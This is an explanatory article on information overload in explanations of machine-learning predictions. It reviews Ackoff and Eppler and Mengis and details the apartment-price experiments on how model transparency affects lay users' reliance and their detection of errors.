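# Information overload in explanations of model predictions: how features, explanations and probabilities affect lay decision makers

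## What a person sees when a model gives advice, and what overload means

A machine-learning model learns from past cases to predict something about a new one, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or what an apartment will sell for. The person who has to act on the prediction often has no training in how such models work. Designers try to help by also showing the facts of the case, the reasons behind the prediction, and the probability that it is right. This information sometimes helps, but sometimes people do worse with it than without it, for instance because it distracts them from the one fact that should settle the case. Researchers call this information overload.

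Home price estimates, such as the Zestimate on the American property site Zillow, are probably the most familiar example. A man who wants to sell his apartment might open such a page and see some facts about it: 900 square feet, two bathrooms, a monthly building fee, the distance to the subway. Each of these is a feature, an input that describes the case. The model's prediction, 460,000 dollars, appears below them. The page may add an explanation, which is anything shown beside the prediction to say how or why the model arrived at it.

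The advice may also include a confidence score, which is the model's estimate, often given as a percentage, of the probability that its prediction is right. If the model sorts cases into classes, such as "will repay" and "will not repay", the score is the probability of the chosen class, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) treats the two terms as equivalent. If the model predicts a price, someone first has to decide what counts as right, such as a sale within 30,000 dollars of the estimate.

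The man then sets his asking price, which can be above or below the estimate. He is a lay user, meaning someone who makes a decision with a model's help but has no training in machine learning and usually none in the task, which here is valuing property.

### Kinds of explanation

Broadly, a designer can explain predictions either by building a simple model and showing its internals, or by leaving a complicated model as it is and explaining its predictions afterwards.

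Suppose the estimate comes from a plain sum: 40,000 dollars, plus 400 dollars for every square foot, plus 30,000 for every bathroom. An apartment of 900 square feet with two bathrooms comes to 460,000 dollars. The model is a clear model if the page shows the seller the whole sum, with its weights visible, and a black-box model if the page shows only the 460,000. Both terms describe what the user sees, regardless of how complicated the model is.

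Feature attribution divides the prediction for a single case among its features. Suppose the average apartment nearby has 800 square feet and one and a half bathrooms, and the sum puts its price at 405,000 dollars. The prediction for this apartment is 55,000 dollars higher, with 40,000 due to floor area and 15,000 to the additional half bathroom. Anyone can work out these shares on paper when the model is a plain sum, but for a complicated model, software has to estimate them, for example by fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one on similar cases.

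A rule gives a condition and the prediction that follows from it. For example, any apartment above 850 square feet with at least two bathrooms gets an estimate above 440,000. An explanation by example shows other cases, such as similar apartments with their sale prices or the past sales that most influenced the model's estimate. A counterfactual gives a change that would alter the estimate. For example, the estimate would drop to 430,000 if the apartment had only one bathroom, or rise to 500,000 if it had another 100 square feet.

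Written explanations put some of this into prose ("the estimate is above the local average mainly because the apartment is larger than most"). A language model can write these explanations at any length, but they may not match the calculation behind the prediction. Notes gathered for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) also mention users who skip long texts and read only the first sentence.

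All of these come on top of the list of features, and some get longer as the model grows. Visible weights need one number per feature, but a counterfactual can still be one sentence long.

### Four goals that need not arrive together

People who argue for explanations tend to promise that users will understand the model, trust it, follow it when it is right and catch it when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021) ran apartment-price experiments with 3,800 participants. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, they object that writers often conflate simplicity, transparency and trustworthiness under the word "interpretability". In their view, nobody can set or measure interpretability directly. Researchers can only change what the screen shows and record what people then do, one outcome at a time. They add that people need different things from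 a model. A regulator asking why a bank refused someone a loan may want something quite different from what an engineer looking for a bug wants.

A fairly clean test of whether people understand a model is to show them a new apartment and ask what price the model will predict. Someone who knows the model's weights can answer to the dollar and still have no idea what the apartment is worth, because the weights describe the model, not the housing market. To catch an error, the user needs knowledge from outside the model. The stock example in research on judgment is the broken leg. A formula may predict very well who will go to the cinema in a given week, but its prediction should be ignored for a man whose leg is in a full cast. Someone has to notice the cast, because studying the formula more closely would not reveal it.

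Understanding a model could even make people less likely to catch its mistakes. A seller who has followed the arithmetic and found it sensible has a reason to accept the result, even for the odd apartment where the arithmetic goes wrong. People can also be mistaken about how much they understand. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), which applies the psychology of information-seeking to explanations, describes how an explanation makes people feel that they understand, and how they then mistake that feeling for an ability to intervene.

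Trust is an attitude that a questionnaire can measure. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes reliance, which is behaviour, as a consequence of trust. But users usually trust the model as a whole, whereas following it when it is right and catching it when it is wrong both require them to judge each prediction separately. If an explanation raises trust in all predictions alike, the user will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

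Following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong is usually called appropriate reliance. Overreliance means accepting its output when it is wrong, but Figliè and colleagues list several competing criteria for when reliance becomes excessive. Some researchers compare how often people accept suggestions with how often the system is correct. Others check whether people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. A stricter criterion is whether people accept wrong suggestions in cases they would have judged correctly alone more often than they accept right suggestions in cases they would have judged incorrectly alone.

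A user can meet all these yardsticks and still accept most of a model's errors. If a model is right on 80 of 100 predictions and a user accepts 80 of the 100 at random, she will on average accept 64 of the 80 right predictions and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Her acceptance rate equals the model's accuracy, and she accepts right and wrong predictions at the same rate, whatever she would have decided alone. An overall acceptance rate can hide these errors, so a study of whether explanations help people catch mistakes has to measure acceptance of wrong predictions separately.

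### Where the idea of overload comes from

Complaints about too much information are older than machine learning. Vannevar Bush, the American engineer and science administrator, wrote in 1945 that a growing mountain of research was slowing people down. *Information overload: The differences that age makes* dates the term "information overload" to the 1960s, when several authors used it without defining it.

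In *Management Misinformation Systems*, Russell Ackoff (1967), an operations researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, attacked the computerised reporting systems that companies were building for their managers. The designers assumed that managers lacked relevant information. Ackoff agreed that they often did, but thought most of them suffered more from too much irrelevant information. He had seen managers receive a daily stock report of about six hundred pages, and he estimated that he himself received 43 hours' worth of unsolicited reading each week. In his view, the two most important jobs of an information system are filtration, which removes irrelevant information, and condensation, which shortens the rest.

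Ackoff had a little evidence for condensation. A panel of experts picked four good articles and four poor ones from the operations research literature. Writers then cut each article to two thirds and to one third of its length, only by deleting words, and also wrote a short abstract. Graduate students each read one version and took an exam that the article's author had written. For the good articles, students who read a third of the text scored about as well as those who read all of it, and only those who read just the abstract did worse. For the poor articles, students who read just the abstract scored highest. Only two students read each version, and Ackoff acknowledged that the sample was far too small for general conclusions. The result is little more than an anecdote, but it illustrates his idea that a text can be shortened without readers learning less, up to a point that depends on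 the material.

Another of his cases is closer to showing people a model's features. An oil company wanted to forecast sales at future service stations. Its marketing managers named almost seventy variables they thought relevant, the researchers added about half as many again, and a regression found some thirty-five statistically significant. A second team then built a model on traffic flow alone, and it predicted sales better. Ackoff concluded that the less people understand something, the more variables they ask for. If he is right, asking lay users what they want to see beside a prediction is a poor way to find out what they need, because those who understand least will ask for the most.

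People cite Ackoff's paper against showing too much, but it also contains a good argument for letting users see how a system works. Ackoff rejected the assumption that managers need to know only how to use an information system, not how it works. One company had spent about two million dollars on equipment for an automatic stock-control system. Using graph paper and a pile of old reports, Ackoff found that the program mixed up the maximum stock level and the reorder level, and that the system was costing almost 150,000 dollars a month more than the manual one it replaced. He thought the managers could have asked the same obvious questions he did, but felt incompetent to do so.

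### Defining overload

Eppler and Mengis (2003) reviewed 97 articles from accounting, marketing, organisation science and information systems in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, the working paper behind their much-cited review *The Concept of Information Overload* (2004). In the definition they call classic, overload occurs when information-processing requirements exceed information-processing capacity. Requirements are the amount of information a person must take in to complete a task, and capacity is the amount that person can take in, both within the time available. The same page can therefore overload a seller who has two minutes but not one who has an afternoon. Other researchers covered in the review consider the quality of the information as well as its quantity, since ambiguous or novel material takes longer to absorb. Others identify overload by feelings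 such as stress or confusion. Belabbes, Ruthven and colleagues (2023) later analysed the concept and likewise found that overload has both emotional and cognitive signs.

The best-known claim in this literature is the inverted U, which goes back to work by Schroder, Driver and Streufert in 1967. As a person receives more information, performance improves at first. Past some point it falls, because the person can no longer work new items into the decision, loses track of priorities and finds earlier items harder to recall. Eppler and Mengis draw the curve with decision accuracy on the vertical axis, but several of the definitions they collect concern how much information people use. Using more information doesn't improve accuracy if the added items are worthless.

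Eppler and Mengis call the curve controversial but finally confirmed. They acknowledge that results were often contradictory, especially in the early marketing studies, partly because of flawed methods, but they find wide agreement that a heavy load can harm accuracy or speed. In a consumer-choice experiment by Malhotra, respondents experienced overload when they had ten or more alternatives to choose from, or information on fifteen or more attributes. Designers of a price estimate should not adopt those figures directly, because their users judge one apartment at a time and a model has already proposed an answer. The curve also rises at first only if the first items are useful, and an irrelevant item does not help even when the load is light.

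Figliè and colleagues point out that no objective instrument measures overload directly, so researchers infer it from poor performance, self-reports, or both. If the only sign of overload is that people did worse, blaming overload just restates the finding. The explanation needs separate support, such as testing a change to the display that should help if overload was the cause and have no effect otherwise.

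### A crowded screen and a full memory

Overload can mean two different problems. One is clutter on a display. Suppose the man selling his apartment pays a monthly building fee of 2,500 dollars, several times what his neighbours pay. Any buyer will want a lower price because of the fee, but the model doesn't account for it. The fee appears in a list of features next to a column of weights, a bar chart and some comparable sales, and he never looks at that row. He has plenty of mental capacity to deal with the fee, but his attention is on the rest of the display.

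Now suppose he tries to check the estimate in his head, multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up as he goes. He has seen every number he needs, but halfway down the list he loses the running total. The problem here is working memory, which holds a few items for a short time while a person does something with them. The demand a task makes on working memory is its cognitive load. Much of the writing on explanations is about this second problem. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), on explanation by example, warns that methods for picking out typical cases tend to pick too many for a lay user to hold in mind, and refers to the psychologist George Miller's old estimate of about seven items, give or take two.

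Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use "information overload" only for the first problem. In a footnote, they explain that they mean visual overload, which affects attention to items on a display, rather than cognitive load in working memory. They acknowledge that other researchers have also linked cognitive load to interpretability.

The two problems often occur together, since searching a crowded page takes effort, but they need different remedies. A calculator would help the man keeping a running total, and a red box around the fee would help the man who overlooked it, but neither remedy would help both men. Deleting half the page might help both, so a study that only compares a long display with a short one cannot show which problem the short one solved. Questionnaires about mental effort can also fail to detect an overlooked fee, because a person who never noticed it may sincerely report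 that the task was easy.

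## The apartment-price experiments: design and results on ordinary cases

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied how many features a model used and whether users could see its weights, to learn how these design choices affect people's decisions. They had found in the literature that writers often assume few features and visible weights make a model interpretable, but rarely test this.

They then measured how well participants could guess the model's predictions, how closely participants followed those predictions when doing so would help, and whether participants corrected the model's large mistakes. They argue that this behaviour, rather than the intuitions of whoever built the model, should determine whether it is interpretable.

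### One set of predictions, four displays

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City. The researchers chose housing prices because many people have thought about buying a home. Their data came from StreetEasy, a property website, and covered sales between 2013 and 2015. Each apartment was described by eight features: floor area, number of bedrooms, number of bathrooms, total number of rooms, maintenance fee, time on the market, distance to the subway and distance to a school.

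The model was a linear regression, which is a weighted sum of features. The version with two features used this formula:

predicted price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, the bathroom adds 350,000 dollars and the floor area 750,000. Subtracting 260,000 leaves a predicted price of 840,000. The apartment sold for 849,000, so the prediction was very close.

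For the version with eight features, the researchers kept those three numbers and fitted weights for the other six features. This version's prediction for the same apartment is 768,930 dollars. The researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest 100,000 dollars before showing it, so users of either version saw 800,000. For the ordinary cases, they picked only apartments where the two rounded predictions agreed. The two versions were also about equally accurate, each accounting for 82 percent of the variation in selling prices.

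The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups. Four groups had a model:

- clear-2: two features, with the weights visible
- clear-8: eight features, with the weights visible
- black-box-2: two features, with the weights hidden
- black-box-8: eight features, with the weights hidden

The fifth group had no model and estimated prices from the apartment's features alone.

The most important part of this design is that all four groups saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour has to come from how the researchers presented the model. If the eight-feature model had made better predictions and people had followed it more closely, the researchers could not have told whether the cause was the display or the better predictions.

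The control has a drawback. In fields such as image recognition, complicated models usually beat simple ones, so a designer has to weigh accuracy against a simpler display, and these experiments leave out that choice. The researchers do point out that participants in the black-box groups had no reason to think the model was a plain sum, and that as far as they knew, it could have been a neural network. That seems right about what participants believed, although a real neural network would make different mistakes.

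### The broken leg problem

Every participant saw all eight features of every apartment, even if their model used only two. Otherwise the two-feature groups would have known less about the apartments, and that alone could have changed their estimates.

Users of the two-feature model could also see six facts about each apartment that the model did not use, including the maintenance fee and the walk to the subway. They had to decide whether any of these facts was a reason to override the model, which decision researchers call the broken leg problem.

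Real decision aids often lack information that their users have. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list eleven examples from the literature. One model of hospital readmission uses seven yes-or-no features, while the staff have the full medical record and 23 further items, such as whether the patient feels unsafe. A screening tool for sleep apnea uses five, while the doctor has also interviewed the patient. A later house-price experiment, *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), deliberately created such a gap by showing participants three features that the model lacked.

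Extra information justifies overriding a model only if it changes the answer by enough, as a cast on the leg does and a slightly longer walk to the subway mostly doesn't. In the apartment experiments, the six features that the two-feature model left out added almost nothing to accuracy, so anyone who overrode it because it left out the subway was probably making a mistake. The researchers did not tell participants this, and they acknowledge that knowing it might have changed how participants viewed the two-feature model.

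This makes comparisons between the two-feature and eight-feature models harder to interpret, because people may have reacted to the facts the model left out as well as to the length of the display. Comparing clear-2 with black-box-2 avoids the problem, since both groups used a model that left out the same six facts.

### What participants did

For Experiment 1, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and divided them into groups of about 250. Everyone received $2.50 regardless of accuracy, so participants may have tried less hard than someone selling their own home.

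The instructions for the clear groups explained the model in plain English ("Each bathroom is worth $350,000"). Participants then had to correctly state how many features the model used before they could continue.

In the training phase, participants saw ten apartments in random order. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate and then learned the actual selling price. The group without a model followed the same steps but saw no prediction.

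The researchers chose these ten apartments to give a fair picture of the model. They drew 5,000 random sets of ten apartments, ranked the model's errors within each set, and averaged across the sets. Then they picked apartments that matched the resulting pattern of errors, which ran from about $500,000 too low to $300,000 too high, with two predictions roughly exact. They chose the ordinary apartments for the testing phase the same way. So during training, participants saw the model do well on some apartments and badly on others, in about the proportions they would see later.

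The testing phase had twelve new apartments and no feedback. For each apartment, participants in the four model groups went through three steps:

1. They saw the features, along with the weights if they were in a clear group, and guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw the model's prediction and rated their confidence that it was right.
3. They gave their own final estimate of the selling price.

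They also rated their confidence in their guess and in their final estimate. Ten of the apartments were ordinary and came in random order. Two unusual ones, which the model badly overpriced, always came last, because people tend to trust a model less once they have seen it fail. The results below cover only the ordinary apartments.

The study's measures need four numbers for each apartment. Call the model's prediction *m*, the participant's guess of that prediction *g*, the participant's own final estimate *u*, and the actual selling price *a*. Then:

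- simulation error = |*m* − *g*|
- deviation = |*m* − *u*|
- prediction error = |*a* − *u*|

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whichever number is larger.

One of the test apartments had one bathroom and 925 square feet. The formula gives 1,015,000 dollars, participants saw a prediction of 1,000,000, and the apartment sold for 925,000. A participant who guessed that the model would predict 1,100,000 would have a simulation error of 100,000. If she then settled on a price of 950,000 after seeing the prediction, her deviation would be 50,000 and her prediction error 25,000, compared with the model's error of 75,000. If she settled on 1,050,000 instead, her deviation would still be 50,000, but her prediction error would be 125,000. Deviation measures how far people move from the model's prediction, so judging whether they were right to move requires the selling price.

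### Results at New York prices

The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. They expected that participants would be best at guessing the predictions of clear-2, and that people would follow clear-2 more closely than black-box-8. These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Group | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
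|---|---|---|---|
| clear-2 | $132k | $155k | $233k |
| clear-8 | $261k | $164k | $248k |
| black-box-2 | $206k | $144k | $232k |
| black-box-8 | $239k | $151k | $234k |
| no model | – | – | $331k |

People in the clear-2 group, who saw a small, clear model, were much better at guessing what their model would predict than people in the other three groups. Their error of $132,000 was still surprisingly large, given that they had the formula in front of them. Anyone who worked it out on paper would have been within $50,000 of the rounded prediction every time, so many participants evidently estimated instead of calculating.

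Seeing the model's weights helped people simulate it only when it had two features. In that case, their average simulation error was 132,000 dollars, compared with 206,000 for people who didn't see the weights. With eight features, people who saw the weights did somewhat worse than those who didn't, with an average error of 261,000 dollars compared with 239,000.

The longer formula is hard to use because someone simulating clear-8 has to multiply eight features by their weights, including distances such as 0.173 miles, and keep a running total. One of the weights also looks wrong, because the model subtracts money for each additional room. This negative weight corrects for the overlap between the number of rooms and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. But the researchers did not record how participants arrived at their guesses. Some may have tried the sum and lost track, which would be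 a problem of working memory, and others may have looked at the display and given up.

People did not follow the clear-2 model more closely than the black-box-8 model. Their predictions differed from the model's by an average of $155,000 for clear-2 and $151,000 for black-box-8. This small difference was in the opposite direction from the one hypothesized and could easily have arisen by chance.

The study probably had enough participants to detect a real effect. The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 50,000 dollars, and their published test result implies a margin of error of only about 12,000 dollars either way. At best, then, clear-2 brought people perhaps 8,000 dollars closer to the model than black-box-8 did, on apartments that sold for well over a million dollars on average.

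If anything, people who saw the model's weights deviated further from its predictions than people who saw only the predictions, by about 12,000 dollars averaged over both feature counts. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 2 percent of the time. However, this was not one of the registered hypotheses, and a later experiment with a different procedure found a difference in the opposite direction, so the result is poor evidence that seeing the weights makes people less willing to follow a model. It does count against the common idea that people will follow a good model more readily once they can see how it works.

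The four groups that had a model misjudged apartment prices by about 237,000 dollars on average, more than a quarter less than the group without one. The type of display made little difference. People would have done better still by simply following the model.

But the model was more accurate than the people using it. The appendix by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues lists the model's predictions and errors for every apartment, from which one can calculate that a person who entered the rounded prediction each time would have had an average error of about 165,000 dollars. Compared with the group that had no model, participants who saw it got a little over half of the improvement they could have had by copying its predictions, and lost the rest by changing them.

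Two of the test apartments show why these changes tended not to help. Both had two bedrooms and one bathroom, with 1,240 and 1,250 square feet. Their fees were similar, and both were less than a tenth of a mile from the subway. Participants saw a prediction of 1,300,000 dollars for each, but one sold for far less, at 999,000, and the other for far more, at 1,550,000. It is hard to see how anyone could have told from the eight features which would sell for more. Perhaps one had a view of the park and the other needed a new kitchen. A local estate agent who had visited both might have known when to override the model, but a lay user who had only the list of features was mostly adding noise.

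Older research found that statistical models often predict better than people, and newer work on house prices fits this finding. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants chose for each house whether to follow an AI's price or give their own, and they tended to make larger errors when they gave their own. Because the choice was theirs, they may have given their own prices for the harder houses, which would explain some of the gap. The apartment experiments avoid this problem because every participant gave an estimate for every apartment.

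### The same apartments at ordinary American prices

A million dollars for a one-bedroom apartment looks absurd to most Americans, and participants who found the prices strange might have responded to the model's predictions in unusual ways. In Experiment 2, the researchers divided the selling prices and maintenance fees by ten to match typical prices in the United States, and changed the name of the neighbourhood. They scaled the formula accordingly, so a bathroom now added $35,000 and a square foot $100. The 750-square-foot apartment came to $84,000 before rounding. The rest of the procedure stayed the same, with 750 new participants.

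| Group | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear-2 | $12k | $14k | $22k |
| clear-8 | $26k | $16k | $26k |
| black-box-2 | $20k | $14k | $23k |
| black-box-8 | $22k | $14k | $23k |
| no model | – | – | $31k |

Almost all the results are close to a tenth of those in Experiment 1. People were again best at guessing the predictions of clear-2, and again followed it no more closely than black-box-8. Visible weights again helped people simulate the two-feature model but not the eight-feature one. All four groups with a model predicted prices more accurately than the group without one, but less accurately than the model itself. New York's prices were evidently not the cause of the original results.

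Experiment 2 repeats the study with new people but uses the same ten ordinary apartments. The researchers kept these cases fixed to reduce noise and make differences between the groups easier to detect. Both experiments also cover only one kind of model in one domain. The researchers mention that their choice of features may have mattered too, since people might have found a model based on bedrooms and bathrooms more natural than one based on bathrooms and floor area. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published the data and code behind every figure and test.

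### What people said about the model and what they did

In Experiment 1, participants saw each prediction and then rated it on a five-point scale, from confident that the model had got it wrong to confident that it had got it right. The clear-2 group's ratings were 0.25 points higher on average than the black-box-8 group's, but the prices they entered followed the model no more closely.

A company that tested its display only with a questionnaire might have concluded that showing the two weights worked, because users would have reported more confidence in the model. The company could easily have assumed that they would also rely on it more.

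The result is fragile, however. The researchers had not registered a hypothesis about confidence, the difference was small, and in Experiment 2 it shrank to almost nothing and was no longer statistically significant. It therefore doesn't show that simple, clear models reliably make people feel more confident. The case for measuring behaviour directly doesn't depend on this result, because people didn't follow clear-2 more closely in either experiment, whatever they said about it.

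### The display with the most information

Clear-8 showed people the most information: eight features, eight weights and a prediction. After running all their experiments, the researchers used the data from the first two to compare clear-8 with the other three model groups. In both experiments, clear-8 did worst on all three measures: its users were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, deviated furthest from them, and made the least accurate estimates of the selling price.

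The last two results are probably related. The model predicted the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than the participants did, so the people whose estimates differed most from its predictions would also tend to be the least accurate.

The accuracy of participants' price estimates differed little among the four model groups. The gap between the best and worst groups was about 16,000 dollars in Experiment 1, or roughly 1 percent of the average selling price, and about 4,000 dollars in Experiment 2, or 3 percent. Simulation error varied far more, by 129,000 dollars in Experiment 1. Participants could be very bad at predicting clear-8's output and still estimate the price almost as accurately as everyone else, because they saw the model's prediction before they had to settle on a price.

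An overall test of the four model groups in Experiment 1 found no significant difference in prediction error. The researchers singled out clear-8 for testing only after seeing on a graph that it looked worst, and choosing a test that way makes a difference look more certain than it is. The same pattern appeared in Experiment 2 with different participants, which makes a fluke less likely.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take the clear-8 results as consistent with information overload, but they acknowledge that the negative weight on total rooms may have made the model look faulty. A participant who noticed that the model lowered the price for an additional room might reasonably have trusted it less and moved further from its predictions. That participant would have read the display closely, which is almost the opposite of being overwhelmed by it. One could test this by giving people an eight-feature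 model whose weights all look sensible. If they still moved further from its predictions, the odd weight could not be the reason.

On ordinary apartments, having a model mattered much more than how it was displayed. In Experiment 1, having any model reduced the average error by about $94,000, nearly six times the largest gap between displays. The researchers suggest that people may be more willing to use a simple, clear model than a complicated or hidden one. If so, showing two weights could improve many decisions by getting people to use the model, even though it does not make them follow it more closely. The researchers did not test this, since participants could not choose whether to have a model.

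## Why people shown the model's internals missed its large mistakes

After ten ordinary apartments, participants in Experiments 1 and 2 came to two that the model badly overpriced. The more extreme one had one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives:

350,000 × 3 + 1,000 × 726 − 260,000 = 1,516,000

Participants saw a rounded price of 1,500,000 dollars for the apartment, which has one bedroom and three bathrooms. With one bathroom, its price would be 816,000 dollars, so the model adds about 700,000 dollars for the other two. It makes this mistake because it prices bathrooms and floor area separately, without adjusting for the number of bathrooms per bedroom. The eight-feature version predicts 1,475,960 dollars, which rounds to the same price.

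Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented this apartment because they found none in their sales data on which both versions of the model made the same large mistake. It has no selling price, so nobody can calculate how far off a participant's estimate was. The researchers instead measured how far each estimate was from the model's price, and took a large difference as a sign that the participant had noticed the mistake and corrected it. But a participant who distrusted the model in general could also give an estimate far from its price without having noticed the bathrooms.

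### One bedroom, three bathrooms

These are the average estimates for the apartment. The two-feature formula gave $151,600 in Experiment 2 because prices there were a tenth of those in Experiment 1.

| Group | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| clear-2 | $1.48M | $146k |
| clear-8 | $1.38M | $136k |
| black-box-2 | $1.36M | $132k |
| black-box-8 | $1.25M | $122k |

In both experiments, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its wrong price. In Experiment 1, users of clear-2, the model that people found easiest to simulate, gave estimates that averaged only about 20,000 dollars below the price on the screen, while those of black-box-8 users averaged about 250,000 below it. If only chance were involved, a difference between the clear and black-box groups at least as large as the one in Experiment 1 would occur about three times in a thousand, and one at least as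 large as in Experiment 2 less than once in a thousand.

The researchers had expected people who could see how the model worked to be better at spotting its mistakes. But they also thought that understanding a model might lead people to accept its predictions, so for Experiment 1 they preregistered only that the groups would differ. The people who saw the model's internals did worse. The researchers preregistered that direction for Experiment 2 and found the same result with new participants.

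In Experiment 1, the clear groups' estimates averaged about 125,000 dollars more than the black-box groups'. Yet the statistical tables in the appendix imply that the clear groups were only about 37,000 dollars closer to the model's price. Because distance is measured the same way above and below the model's price, both figures can be right only if people in the clear groups went above that price more often, or by more. Some people who saw the weights evidently thought that 1.5 million dollars was too little.

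The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000 after 225 days on the market. The two-feature model predicted $1,190,000 and the eight-feature model $1,099,550, so the two-feature and eight-feature groups can't be fairly compared. The clear and black-box groups can be, and they did not differ reliably in their distance from the model's price in either experiment. The researchers suggest that one extra bathroom may not be strange enough for people to react to.

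This apartment had a selling price to compare estimates with, and in both experiments people who saw the weights were less accurate than people who didn't. The direction in which people moved from the model's price probably explains the disagreement again, because moving away from that price improved an estimate only if people moved down.

All four groups with a model also priced this apartment less accurately than the group without one, although they did better than the model itself. On ordinary apartments, having a model had helped.

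### First estimates before the model appears

The researchers ran Experiment 3 mainly because they doubted their own measure of how closely people follow a model. Two people might settle on $1,400,000 for the three-bathroom apartment, $100,000 below the model's prediction. Before seeing the prediction, the first had estimated $900,000 and the second $1,300,000. Their deviation from the prediction is the same, even though the model changed the first person's estimate far more.

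Weight of advice, a common measure in research on how people take advice, separates these cases. Call the person's first estimate *u*₁, the final estimate *u*₂ and the model's prediction *m*. Then:

weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

The person who started at $900,000 moved $500,000 of the $600,000 between her first estimate and the model's price, so her weight of advice was 0.83. The person who started at $1,300,000 moved $100,000 of $200,000, which gives 0.5. A value of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The researchers left out cases where the first estimate already equaled the advice, because the formula would divide by zero.

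A thousand new participants estimated the prices of the same twelve apartments twice. In the first half of the test, they priced all twelve without a model and didn't know they would later see one. In the second half, they saw their first estimate for each apartment, then the model's prediction, and then gave a final estimate. They no longer had to guess what the model would predict. A fifth group saw the black-box-8 display labeled "Human Expert" instead of "Model", and followed its predictions about as closely as the black-box-8 group followed the model's.

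On the ordinary apartments, average weight of advice was 0.64 in both clear groups, 0.55 for black-box-2 and 0.60 for black-box-8. The researchers had preregistered a comparison between clear-2 and black-box-8, and that difference could easily have arisen by chance. Across both feature counts, people who saw the model's weights followed it a little more closely than those who didn't, the opposite of the result in Experiment 1.

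Surprisingly, the clear models had no obvious disadvantage on the unusual apartments in Experiment 3. The appendix tables imply that clear-model users ended up only about $3,000 closer to the model's wrong price for the three-bathroom apartment than black-box users did, with a margin of error of roughly $27,000 either way. The gap had been $37,000 in Experiment 1 and, converted to New York prices, $67,000 in Experiment 2. A small disadvantage may have remained in Experiment 3, but probably not one as large as before.

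### Overload or anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two explanations for why seeing the weights made people worse at catching the model's large mistakes in the first two experiments but not in the third, and thought both might apply.

One possible explanation is information overload. People who saw the model's weights may have had too much detail in front of them to notice an apartment's strange layout. In Experiment 3, participants had already looked at and priced every apartment before any weights appeared, so they had a better chance of noticing that one had three bathrooms but only one bedroom.

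The other explanation is anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate towards it. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. A clear-2 user who had worked out the formula would have seen a guess of about $1.5 million. Black-box users guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a more sensible number. In Experiment 3, the screen instead showed participants' own first estimate of the price, which the model could not have influenced.

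The researchers had to consider both possibilities because they had changed several things at once. Participants in Experiment 3 also had a shorter training phase, with three apartments instead of ten and no model, so they had not seen the model make reasonable predictions during training. That alone might have made them more willing to overrule it.

### A warning in red

For Experiment 4, the researchers used the procedure of Experiment 1 without the guessing step, so nobody could anchor on a guess of the model's output. They recruited 800 new participants, used only the two-feature model, and randomly assigned people to see its weights or not. About half of each group also got a warning with the unusual apartments. A 2019 version of the paper reproduces the warning, which appeared in red: "This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms." In a second line, the researchers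 asked participants to take the layout into account in their predictions.

Participants trained on five apartments and then priced five ordinary ones. They next priced two invented apartments, the 726-square-foot one from the earlier experiments and a stranger one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,140,000 for the smaller apartment, of which $700,000 is again due to the second and third bathrooms. The researchers varied the order of the two invented apartments and always put an ordinary one between them.

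They also changed how they measured correction. Instead of the distance from the model's price, they used the participant's estimate minus the model's price, so that someone who raised an inflated price no longer got credit for correcting it. These are the average estimates:

| Group | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| two-feature formula | $1.516M | $1.14M |
| clear, no warning | $1.43M | $1.03M |
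| black box, no warning | $1.32M | $0.92M |
| clear, with warning | $1.27M | $0.89M |
| black box, with warning | $1.27M | $0.84M |

Without the warning, people again stayed closer to the wrong price when they saw the weights, by 110,000 dollars on each apartment. For each apartment, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a thousand.

The warning lowered people's estimates, especially in the clear group, who saw the model's weights. For the 726-square-foot apartment, estimates fell by 160,000 dollars in the clear group and 50,000 in the black-box group, which left the two groups level. For the 350-square-foot apartment, they fell by 140,000 dollars in the clear group and 80,000 in the black-box group, leaving a gap of 50,000 dollars that could be due to chance.

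The researchers conclude that seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage when people were warned. They tested for a gap separately with and without the warning, but report no test of whether the gap was smaller with it. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the gap for the 726-square-foot apartment shrank by more than chance would easily explain. For the 350-square-foot apartment, it shrank from $110,000 to $50,000, which could well be chance.

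Even people who saw the warning still added a lot to their price estimates for the extra bathrooms. The model's formula prices a one-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet at $816,000, and a slightly larger real one in the training phase of Experiment 1 sold for $849,000. If the three-bathroom version is worth about the same, people who saw the warning corrected only about a third of the model's error.

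### Does overload explain the results?

Experiment 4 is fairly good evidence against anchoring on one's own guess as the main cause. Clear-2 users priced the 726-square-foot apartment 120,000 dollars higher than black-box-2 users did in Experiment 1, which included the guessing step, and 110,000 dollars higher in Experiment 4, which didn't. Anchoring may still have mattered in other ways, since everyone saw the model's price before giving their own.

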